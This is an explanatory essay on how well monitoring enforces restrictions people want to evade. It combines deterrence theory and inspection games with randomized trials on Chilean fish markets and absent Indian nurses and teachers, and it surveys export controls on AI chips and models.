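# How well monitoring enforces restrictions that people want to evade

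## What does it mean to enforce a restriction by monitoring?

Enforcing a restriction by monitoring means watching the people it binds, finding those who break it and penalizing them. Tax offices, factory inspectors and arms-control bodies all work this way. Every September, for example, Chile bans catching and selling hake, the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, while the fish reproduces. Inspectors visit the outdoor markets where consumers buy most of their hake and fine vendors who have it for sale. Many vendors keep selling it out of sight, or move their sales to days and markets where they expect no inspector. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a randomized trial run with the national fisheries authority, found that these inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them.

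A restriction is a rule that forbids or limits something some people want to do. Monitoring means collecting information about behavior in order to find breaches of the rule. It becomes intrusive when it involves examining private or confidential things, such as bodies, homes, bank accounts, business premises or data. A urine test or an audit of a company's computer logs is much more intrusive than a glance at a fish stall, which is barely intrusive.

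Where monitoring takes place also matters. Enforcers look for a chokepoint, a stage that most of the restricted activity must pass through and that few parties control. The Chilean authority could hardly watch the boats, because small-scale fishermen go out at night from hundreds of coastal villages, about three quarters of them rural. It instead inspected the markets, which were closer to being a chokepoint. Each vendor there rents a spot from the municipality and typically sets up in the same place twice a week.

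### The enforcement chain

Monitoring by itself produces only information. To enforce a restriction, someone must observe a breach, recognize it as a breach, trace it to a person and punish that person. An inspector enforcing a ban on selling hake, for example, has to visit a market stall on a day when the vendor has hake, look where it is kept, distinguish it from the legal fish beside it and impose a fine that the vendor actually has to pay. Tracing the breach is easy in this case because the vendor is standing behind the counter, but it can be the hard step in other settings, as when a camera films a flagrant breach by someone nobody can identify.

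Each step can fail, and since each depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Suppose that inspectors observe 80% of breaches, recognize 80% of those for what they are, trace half of the recognized ones to a culprit and punish half of the culprits. The chance that a given breach ends in a penalty is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16%.

The first three links give the detection probability, the chance that someone notices a breach and traces it to the person who committed it. Here it is 32%, but only half of the culprits traced are punished, so the probability of punishment is 16%. Cameras that caught every breach would raise this only to 20%, whereas punishing every culprit already traced would double it. The overall probability can never exceed that of the weakest link, so spending money on a link that is already strong achieves little.

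In *Strengthening the Weakest Links*, Akella and Cannon applied this reasoning to environmental crime. They argued that arresting more poachers hardly changes the overall disincentive to poach if courts still seldom convict. The weak link can also be inside the enforcing body. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a 2008 study by Banerjee and colleagues of a scheme to monitor and punish delinquent nurses. The scheme worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it was having no effect.

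Whether a 16% chance of a penalty deters someone depends on how large the penalty is, how much they gain from the breach and how likely they think the penalty is.

### Who holds the information

Forms of monitoring differ mainly in who knows what happened. With periodic inspection, the inspector knows what was on the premises during the visit, but only the monitored party knows what was there the rest of the time. The monitored party also learns from each visit how inspectors search. For example, a vendor who notices that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back of a stall can hide banned hake there.

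Continuous sensors, such as street cameras, gauges in factory chimneys and tracking devices on ships, record what happens between visits. The information goes to whoever runs the device and reads its output, and it helps the enforcer only if the monitored party cannot tamper with it. Tampering is a real worry with a gauge on a factory's own chimney and much less of one with a satellite.

Under self-reporting, regulators get nearly all their information from the party with the most reason to distort it. Income tax returns work this way, and so does much pollution control, where a plant measures its own discharges and reports the figures. Regulators accept this because it is cheap and covers everyone, and they back it with occasional inspections and penalties for false statements. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey of US evidence on pollution, workplace safety and tax,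 Alm and Shimshack (2014) give particular attention to the hazards of judging compliance from polluters' own figures.

Third-party reporting gets the information from someone with no stake in the breach, such as an employer who reports wages or a bank that reports interest. An employee whose employer has already told the tax office her salary has little room to understate it. But this only works for what the third party knows. When Ecuador's tax authority got better information on firms' revenue, firms raised their reported costs to match and paid the same total tax as before, according to work by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite.

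Identity checks establish who a person is, which the enforcer needs to know whenever the same act is lawful for some people and forbidden to others. Bars check ages, and banks must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a seller to verify a customer's identity before or while serving them.

In June 2026, the US government ordered the artificial intelligence company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models. The order followed a report that the safeguards on one of the models could be bypassed. Anthropic could not reliably verify every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The government lifted the order on June 30, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. An enforcer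 that cannot tell which customers are restricted must either let some breaches through or block legitimate users.

### Evasion, avoidance and displacement

People who dislike a restriction can respond in several ways besides obeying it. Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach from the monitor. The vendor with hake in the cooler is evading, and hiding the fish there is a defensive action, a step that takes money or effort but lowers the chance of a penalty when the inspector comes. Legal avoidance achieves much the same result without breaking the rule. For example, a taxpayer who moves savings into a tax-exempt account pays less tax and has nothing to hide.

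Displacement is the movement of the forbidden activity to a time, place, method or product that the monitor watches less. For example, a vendor who learns that inspectors come on Wednesdays may sell hake on Sundays instead. This is also evasion, because the Sunday sale is still illegal. Displacement can also be avoidance, if the activity moves to a place where the rule does not apply.

An enforcer needs to know whether it faces evasion, avoidance or displacement because the remedies differ. Closer inspection can expose evasion, but only a change in the rule can stop avoidance. Displacement calls for wider coverage, and a monitor who looks only at the original spot will mistake it for success. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a 2017 study by Blattman and colleagues in which intensive policing moved crime to nearby areas and had no effect on violent crime overall.

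### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

The number of breaches a monitoring program records depends on how well people hide their breaches as well as on how many they commit, so the count alone can't show how well the program works. Suppose that 100 vendors sell hake in the first year of a ban and inspectors catch 40 of them, and that in the second year inspectors catch 20. Perhaps half the vendors have stopped selling it and inspectors still catch 40% of the rest. Or perhaps all 100 are still selling it but hide it better, so inspectors catch only 20% of them. The inspectors' records would be the same in both cases. The count can also mislead in the other direction, because an authority that doubles its inspections may record more breaches in a year when fewer people are breaking the rule.

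Only an independent measure of compliance, one the monitored party cannot influence, can separate the two cases. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak used mystery shoppers, trained surveyors who looked like ordinary customers and tried to buy hake in each market during the ban. They matched the shoppers' daily reports with the inspectors' logbook to see how vendors behaved after an inspection. The method works because a vendor can hide fish from an inspector but must let customers know about it to sell it. However, a vendor who sells only to regulars would look compliant to a stranger, and a purchase shows that hake was for sale but not how much was sold.

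Pollution can be measured independently, for example by satellite. Alm and Shimshack conclude that inspections and sanctions deter polluters to an important degree, although deterrence cannot explain every pattern in how firms behave. Some of the evidence in this field comes from firms' own reports, which are reliable only if the firms are honest, so independent measures help in judging how far to trust that conclusion. Such measures are scarcest where buyer and seller know each other and neither has any reason to talk, as in much smuggling.

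### Chips, cloud services and AI models

Several of the newest restrictions concern AI. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers. A company can buy these chips or rent time on chips in somebody else's data center through a cloud service. Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download and run.

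The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is in charge of the restrictions. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume of the same product that goes to US customers, and know-your-customer checks by the recipient to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

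For several years, renting time on advanced chips looked like a clear case of legal avoidance. An October 2023 US rule barred exports of the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's own guidance had put the service of providing computing capacity outside its export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

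A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed the rental route on November 19, 2026. The agency now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered renting. If that reading stands, companies that thought they were avoiding the restriction by renting were violating it.

The new rule requires a license when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the compute threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip capability. The duty can also arise after the sale, if a data center takes on such a customer. Separately, exports of these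 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

Exporters must keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make on their customers and on who owns those customers. If a data center refuses to supply this information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This resembles third-party reporting, but a data center earns money from the customers it vets, so it lacks the indifference that makes an employer's wage report reliable.

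Companies restrict access to their models as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that, under a policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, Anthropic refuses service to people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, and to overseas companies controlled by owners there. Anthropic may ask a user for a government ID and a selfie. In September 2025, it had already barred firms more than 50% owned from such regions, because Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) lists distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as one concern.

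A developer loses control of model weights once it publishes them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States adopted a control on certain advanced closed weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

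China has proposed its own export controls on AI models, in a draft open for comment until November 15, 2026. The draft would cover models above set technical thresholds, including 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations or two trillion parameters (weights), as Shivam (2026) explained in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. It would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. For an open-weight model, a licensing requirement of this kind has to be enforced before publication, while only the developer has a copy.

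## When should monitoring deter people, in theory?

The restrictions described so far work only if people expect to lose more than they gain by breaking them. Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, is the standard formal treatment of this idea. Becker assumed that a person commits an offense when they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In this account, offenders can have the same psychology as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

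Write v for the gain from a breach, θ for the detection probability and Ω for the penalty. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a breach pays when

v > θΩ.

The penalty therefore has to exceed v/θ. If a breach has a 16% chance of being punished, as in the enforcement chain above, the penalty must be more than 6.25 times the gain. A trader who makes $100 from an illegal sale will stop only if the fine is above $625.

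The expected fine is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the fine, so an enforcer can lower one and raise the other without changing it. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average. But raising the probability of detection takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines. The case for this policy is stronger if offenders dislike risk.

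Few legal systems go that far, and Becker's evidence gave one reason. Judges, and the early statistical studies he cited, suggested that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range, so rare but enormous fines are no longer best. A fine also can't take more than the offender owns, and prison, the usual substitute, costs everyone else money. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, add that harsher penalties call for slower and more careful prosecution, because a corrupt official or an honest mistake can then do more damage. Raising the penalty Ω may therefore lower the chance that a culprit is punished.

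### When people can pay to hide

Becker's condition assumes that the enforcer sets the detection probability. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model of the Chilean fish markets, the vendor has some control over it. Inspectors visit with probability θ and always catch a vendor who sells hake openly. But the vendor can pay c for a defensive action, such as keeping the fish in a cooler at the back, which avoids the fine with probability g. The detection probability for a hidden sale is then θ(1 − g).

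The vendor has three options. Not selling is worth 0. Selling openly is worth v − θΩ on average, and selling covertly is worth v − θ(1 − g)Ω − c. Hiding the fish saves gθΩ in expected fines and costs c, so an open sale is better as long as

θ ≤ c / (Ωg).

Above that rate the vendor hides the fish, and goes on selling it until the expected fine and the cost of hiding use up the whole gain. That happens when

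θ > (v − c) / (Ω(1 − g)).

Hiding can be worthwhile only if g is greater than c/v. Otherwise, the vendor switches from selling openly to not selling at Becker's threshold of v/Ω.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak simulated the model with a fine of 18, a hiding cost of 0.1 and gains that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and averaged 1. The table gives the inspection rates at which a vendor with the average gain changes behavior.

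| Chance that hiding avoids the fine | Vendor starts hiding at | Vendor stops selling at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (hiding is impossible) | never | 5.6% |
| 70% (the simulation's long-run value) | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 50% |

Hiding that works 70% of the time triples the inspection rate needed for deterrence, and hiding that works 90% of the time triples it again. Better searching can therefore substitute for many extra inspections. If training inspectors to look in the coolers cut g from 90% to 70%, it would deter people as much as tripling either the number of visits or the fine.

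Vendors also vary around the average. A vendor who gains 1.5 from selling will keep selling until the inspection rate passes 26%, while one who gains 0.5 stops at about 7%. And v may change, because enforcement that makes a banned good scarce can raise its price.

### Inspections that teach

Vendors do not know θ or g in advance, but learn both from being inspected. Each visit raises the vendor's estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages selling. But it also shows the vendor how inspectors search, which makes hiding more effective.

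In the simulation, vendors start out expecting an inspection on 5% of days, just under the 5.6% that would stop a vendor with the average gain. Hiding hardly works until the sixth visit, and by the eighth it works almost 70% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume that a vendor gives the initial 5% guess as much weight as 100 days of experience. The model's formulas then give the following history under two inspection regimes.

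| | Inspected every second day | Inspected three days in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stops selling openly after | day 2 | day 4 |
| Starts selling covertly after | day 14 | day 24 |
| Stops again after about | day 36 | day 90 |
| Days of selling in a 30-day ban | 18 | 10 |
| Days of selling in a 90-day ban | 24 | 70 |

More frequent inspection stops the vendor sooner, but the vendor also learns to hide fish sooner. For a ban that lasts a month, less frequent inspection works better. Over three months, more frequent inspection works much better, because the vendor eventually accepts that inspections are that frequent and that even well-hidden fish is not worth the risk. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated runs at these two inspection rates. More frequent inspection did worse between about the 12th and 24th periods and better after that.

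The result in the table depends heavily on the assumption that vendors learn the loopholes from every visit, even when they are not selling. If vendors could learn only by hiding fish and seeing whether the inspector found it, the vendor in the table would stop on day 2 or 4 and never find out that hiding works. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak considered their assumption "somewhat realistic" for fish markets, where vendors can watch a search even when they have nothing illegal on the stall. The assumption would be much less realistic for an audit conducted behind closed doors.

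### When the inspector also has a choice

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but inspections cost money, and an agency that finds no violations has reason to do fewer of them. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that ignoring this leads to serious errors. He compared going out without an umbrella when it might rain with speeding when police might be on the road. The number of people who speed affects how much policing there is, while the number who go out has no effect on the rain. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent like the weather.

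His example was a game between drivers and police, and it works the same way in a fish market. Suppose a vendor gains 1 by selling hake and is fined 18 if caught. An inspection costs the agency 1, and the agency gains 4 from catching a seller. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells | vendor −17, agency 3 | vendor 1, agency 0 |
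| Vendor complies | vendor 0, agency −1 | vendor 0, agency 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the agency inspects, the vendor complies. The agency then stops inspecting, the vendor sells again, and the agency resumes inspecting. In the only equilibrium, each side randomizes between its two actions in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. The vendor is indifferent when 1 − 18q = 0, where q is the inspection rate, so the agency inspects 5.6% of the time. The agency is indifferent when 4p − 1 = 0, where p is the rate of illegal selling, so the vendor sells illegally 25% of the time.

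The fine appears only in the equation for inspections. If the government doubles it to 36, the inspection rate falls to 2.8% and vendors still sell illegally 25% of the time. Selling drops at first, but then the agency notices and inspects less, and the vendors come back. Tsebelis showed that rewards for obeying the law have the same effect, and he titled a follow-up article *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He argued that a government has to change the monitoring agency's payoffs to reduce violations. In the fish market example, halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the agency's payoff from catching a vendor would halve illegal selling.

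Tsebelis found some support in a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence was too weak to confirm that penalties deter. But poor data could make the evidence inconclusive even if penalties do deter people. Tsebelis himself noted that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which would hide a real effect.

A stronger objection to the theory is that its result fails when the policy-maker moves first, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* Suppose the agency announces that it will inspect 6% of the time and does so. The average vendor then stops selling. If the agency can afford only 4%, vendors carry on at a fine of 18 but stop once the fine passes 25, so the size of the fine matters. Tsebelis had also considered an agency that moves first but reached the opposite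 conclusion, arguing that it would want to cut inspections as soon as violations stopped. They disagree about whether an agency can commit to inspecting even when it finds no violations. A legal minimum number of inspections might make that possible, while a budget that depends on the number of violations found would make it harder.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, even when neither side moves first, the result holds only if choices are all-or-nothing and changes in payoffs are small. A vendor who can choose how much hake to sell, or a driver who can choose how fast to go, can respond to a higher fine in more ways than one who can only obey or disobey. If a fine were cut to less than the gain from a breach, the breach would be worthwhile even under constant inspection.

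Chiarini and Marzano challenged a different assumption, that the offender's penalty doesn't affect the inspector's reward. A tax office that collects the fines it imposes has more reason to audit when the fines are larger. If the tax bill is $1,000, an audit costs $100 and the penalty is 50% on top of the unpaid tax, then in their version of the game taxpayers evade 6.7% of the time and the office audits 67% of the time. If the penalty rises to 100%, evasion falls to 5% and audits to 50%. The harsher penalty still reduces monitoring, as Tsebelis held, but it also reduces violations.

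They also doubted that anyone in these games really randomizes. In equilibrium a vendor earns the same from selling as from complying, so the vendor has no reason to sell exactly 25% of the time. They preferred an interpretation from the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which each person has small private reasons to lean one way and acts on them. A 25% rate of selling then means that about a quarter of vendors have reasons that favor selling, and their choices look random to an agency that cannot see those reasons.

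I think the commitment point is the strongest of these replies, but it doesn't answer all of Tsebelis's argument. Successful monitoring removes the evidence that it is needed, so an agency that is free to cut back will be tempted to.

### Surprise checks and concentrated ones

An agency with a fixed number of inspections still has to decide where and when to use them, and surprise helps. Some groups of Chilean vendors trade six days a week, moving between three markets. If inspectors always come on Wednesday, vendors face no risk on the other five days. Picking the day at random creates a 16.7% risk every day. That is three times the risk needed to deter the average vendor who cannot hide fish, and about the level needed to deter one who hides it well. However, the draw has to be independent each day. Under a strict quota of one visit a week, vendors inspected on Tuesday would know that the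 rest of the week is safe.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite two theoretical results that favor unpredictable monitoring. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random audits are better than fixed ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. In Okat's (2016) model, as Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe it, random audits are best even when monitoring costs nothing, and fewer audits can deter more fraud, because people learn the weaknesses of an audit method by facing it repeatedly.

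But spreading checks around can leave them too thin to deter anyone. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked this out for vendors who alternate between two markets. With the numbers used above, experienced vendors stop selling in a market only when its inspection rate passes 16.7%. An agency that can manage rates adding up to 40% should put 20% in each market, which stops sales in both. If it can manage only 25%, putting 12.5% in each would stop nobody. In the long run, it does better to put the whole 25% in one market and leave the other uninspected. While vendors were still learning, the unpredictable schedule usually did better in the simulations.

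*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) proved a more general version. In its simplest example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would do so unless they were certain to be caught. The police cannot tell them apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, which deters none of the potential criminals, and the crime rate is 50%. Suppose instead that half the population has brown eyes, that eye color is unrelated to crime, and that the police announce they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. All the brown-eyed citizens obey the law, and the crime rate falls to 25%.

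Whether this works in general depends on how crime responds to each additional check. If each check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone at the same rate. If light checking deters few people and heavy checking deters many, they should divide the population into two groups and concentrate on one. A third level of checking never helps. The police can also compare crime in the two groups to estimate what more checking would achieve. In the example, one extra check would reduce the crime rate from 25% to 24.5%.

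"Random" here means that the target is chosen arbitrarily. The crackdown itself can't be a surprise, because it deters only people who know they are in it. Eeckhout and colleagues used the example of police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. The police announced which stretch of highway would have radar controls during a given six-hour period, but not the exact location of the machine, and rotated the stretches.

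For a crackdown to deter, people must also be unable to move from the watched group to the unwatched one. Nobody can change eye color, and a commuter may have only one sensible road to work, but a fish vendor can easily wait to sell hake until a day without checks. If everyone who wants to break the rule can move freely, the crackdown only shifts violations to unwatched places or times. In practice, people need time to find out where the checks are. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that police can use that delay to concentrate on the most productive location before offenders adjust. They model offenders as learning by trial, like gamblers finding out which slot machine pays best, so how long concentration works depends on how quickly offenders learn.

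The case for concentrating is also stronger when people are hard to deter. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams. He argues that it is better to announce exactly what the test will cover for students who find learning difficult, because an incentive spread over the whole syllabus would be too weak to make them study. Likewise, in the two-market example, an agency with 25% of capacity to allocate should split its checks evenly if vendors can't hide their fish, since 12.5% in each market is more than enough to stop them. It has to choose one market only if vendors hide fish well.

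### Watching past offenders more closely

An enforcer can also sort people by their record. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain how regulators with small fines and few inspections could get firms to comply. In his model, firms with a good record face light inspection. A firm caught in a violation moves to a closely watched group and can return by passing an inspection.

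Suppose that a firm saves 1 a month by violating a rule. Inspectors visit firms in the watched group in half of all months and fine violators 1.2, so the expected fine is 0.6 and a firm that considered only the current month would violate. They visit firms in the lightly inspected group in one month out of ten, and only move violators they catch to the watched group. A firm that always violates ends up watched permanently and nets 0.4 a month. A firm that complies while watched leaves that group after two months on average, then violates for ten months on average before it is caught again, so it nets 0.83 a month. The firm therefore complies while watched, even though the fine alone would not make it do so.

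Inspectors make about two visits a year to each firm under this scheme. If they spread the same visits evenly and charged the same fine, the expected fine would be 0.2 a month and no firm would comply. Targeting therefore produces some compliance with a fine that would otherwise produce none, although in this example firms comply only one sixth of the time. It also relies on the record following the firm, because an owner who can close the business and reopen under another name returns to the lightly inspected group.

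## What happened when monitoring was tested in randomized trials?

Models of inspection rely on guesses about how fast people learn and how well they hide, and randomized trials can test those guesses. These trials assign monitoring by lottery, then compare the monitored and unmonitored groups. Without random assignment, inspections can look useless or even harmful, because agencies normally send inspectors to the places with the most violations.

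### Fish inspectors in Chile

The Chilean trial ran during the ban of September 2015. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included all 280 outdoor markets in the country's five central regions outside Santiago. The vendors work in 106 circuits, groups that move together between neighborhoods during the week. The lottery assigned 83 circuits to inspections, in which two officials were to search every fish stall in a market, confiscate any hake and fine the vendor $200. The fine equaled about two weeks' earnings, or the revenue from about 185 hake at the average price of $1.08. The inspectors did not know that they were part of a study.

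The lottery also determined each circuit's inspection schedule. In 39 of the inspected circuits, officials were supposed to visit on a fixed timetable, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers kept changing the day. Some circuits were due one visit a week and others two. Separately, the fisheries authority sent letters, handed out flyers and hung posters in some neighborhoods, asking people to respect the ban.

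Twenty-nine surveyors acted as mystery shoppers and made about 900 visits to stalls. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' typical customers. They asked for hake even if none was on display, and nobody told them which markets had inspections.

The table shows how much more the share of stalls offering hake fell than in the comparison markets, in percentage points. Standard errors are in parentheses. An effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

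| | Hake on open display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 (8.2) | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Information campaign only | −13.3 (6.6) | −13.1 (7.4) |
| Both | −17.9 (7.4) | −13.9 (9.4) |
| Inspections on changing days | – | −19.2 (9.4) |
| Inspections on a fixed timetable | – | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Inspections once a week | – | −16.2 (9.0) |
| Inspections twice a week | – | −7.0 (9.5) |

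Before the inspections began, about 43% of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake, compared with roughly 90% of stalls in a normal month. Open sales in those markets then fell by another 21 percentage points without any program. The table therefore measures the effect of adding inspections to a ban that many vendors were already obeying.

Inspections clearly reduced open sales of hake. But the effect shrinks to 13.0 points when hidden and "frozen" hake are included, and the data are then consistent with anything from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 4. The researchers had not expected vendors to put hake on ice and say they had bought it in August, before the ban. The law made no exception for frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who claimed this. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer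 were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or "freezing" it. After a fourth visit, almost all of them were. The shoppers found neither practice in comparison markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected one. The inspectors recorded illegal hake in their logbooks at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. The shoppers had no safe way to learn whether any vendor had bribed an inspector.

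Making inspections unpredictable made the largest difference. Inspections on changing days reduced sales by 19.2 points, while those on a fixed timetable reduced them by 6.0, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). The same vendor also tended to sell more hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors didn't visit. This is weaker evidence because the agency, not the lottery, chose which market in a circuit to visit.

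More frequent inspection was less than half as effective as weekly inspection, and the gap between the two groups grew toward the end of the month. The learning model predicts a gap in this direction for a short ban. However, a gap this large would appear by chance about 28% of the time, so the trial is only weak evidence that an agency should hold back inspections.

The agency also failed to inspect 31% of the circuits assigned to inspections and inspected 22% of the circuits meant to have none, according to the inspectors' records. The trial therefore probably understates what the planned visits would have achieved. Its comparison group was small, since only nine of the 106 circuits were assigned neither inspections nor the campaign.

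The information campaign did about as well as inspections on the broader measure, and vendors in markets with only the campaign did not hide or freeze any hake, since they had nothing to gain by hiding fish from customers. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimated that the campaign cost $4.98 for each hake saved, against $4.51 for inspections on changing days, $13.11 for those on a fixed timetable and $17.79 for frequent ones. The gap between the first two is small relative to the margins of error. The government expanded the campaign in 2016. Inspections might have needed constant revision as vendors found new ways around them.

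### Nurses and their supervisors

The Chilean inspectors could be fooled, but they had no obvious reason to protect the vendors. In a trial in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, the people who applied the penalties had a reason to protect the nurses being monitored. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied rural health posts that were closed more than half the time because the nurse was absent. A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed tamper-resistant date and time stamping machines, which nurses had to use to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The district health office promised to dock the pay of any nurse absent for more than half of those days in a month, and to suspend her if it happened in a second month.

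In one part of the trial, the charity monitored nurses at 33 single-nurse posts on Mondays, with 39 other posts for comparison. During independent surprise visits from May to October 2006, nurses were present on 59% of Mondays at monitored posts and 30% at the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% for both groups. By July 2007, monitored nurses were less likely to be at work than unmonitored ones.

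Recorded absences did not rise as attendance collapsed. Instead, the records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly at a meeting or doing health work elsewhere, and more days when the machine was out of order. Some machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine went unmonitored until program staff could meet her at the post to replace it, so she had a reason to stay away.

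Nurses needed the cooperation of the health officials who supervised them to get exempt days. Official meetings had not become more frequent, but reported field work, such as surveys and immunization, had increased, and nobody could check it. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that officials had faced pressure from the nurses but could not openly cancel a scheme that the head of the district wanted, so they kept the penalties officially in place and excused the absences. Patients did not object to the absences either, and no more of them came even when nurse attendance was high.

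### A rule that nobody could waive

Seva Mandir had already achieved much better results with teachers in the same district. It ran small village schools with one teacher each, and about 44% of teachers were absent on a typical day. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010) followed 57 schools that received a camera and 56 that did not. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

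Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, then about $23. Those with cameras earned 500 rupees for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each day beyond that. Over 30 months of surprise visits, teachers with cameras were present 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the others.

Teachers rarely cheated. The researchers had both photographs and a surprise visit for 1,337 school days, and the two agreed in 80% of cases. In another 13%, the school was open but the photographs did not qualify. In only 4%, the teacher had left partway through a day that the photographs showed as worked. Teachers also gained little by breaking the camera, because they had to report a fault within 48 hours. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* reports that they received credit only for the first day of the breakdown.

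The pay formula also helps separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. A teacher who has missed too many days to get past ten that month earns nothing extra by attending the remaining days, although the camera still records attendance. Such teachers often stayed away until a new month reset the count, when their attendance rose by 46 percentage points in one estimate. Teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the financial incentive alone could account for the difference between the two groups of schools.

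The key difference between the teachers' program and the nurses' was who could excuse an absence. The charity used a fixed rule to calculate the teachers' pay from photographs. IPA says the program succeeded because neither teachers nor their supervisors could hide or excuse absences. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes from the nurses' program that supervisors with any discretion over penalties will quickly undermine them.

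The two trials also differed in job security. The teachers worked for a charity on short contracts, with many applicants waiting for their jobs, while many of the nurses were tenured government staff. But job security cannot be the whole explanation, because the nurses' trial also covered a second group on yearly contracts, whose attendance on monitored days fell from over 60% to about 30%.

### Fingerprints without penalties

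A later trial tested what better information does when nobody acts on it. The state of Karnataka, in southern India, gave fingerprint readers to 140 of 322 rural health centers, chosen by lottery. Staff had to scan a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to a central office. The state planned to deduct unexplained absences from each person's leave. Before the program started, doctors were present in only 36% of surprise checks (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2014, *Deal with the Devil*).

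No deductions were made. Each one required a formal notice, a reply from the employee, action by a local health officer and in some cases approval by two more offices. The state had told the local officers to grant extra exemptions only rarely, but they approved almost all requests. When state officials reprimanded these officers over video calls, attendance did not change. The readers were working in only two thirds of surprise checks.

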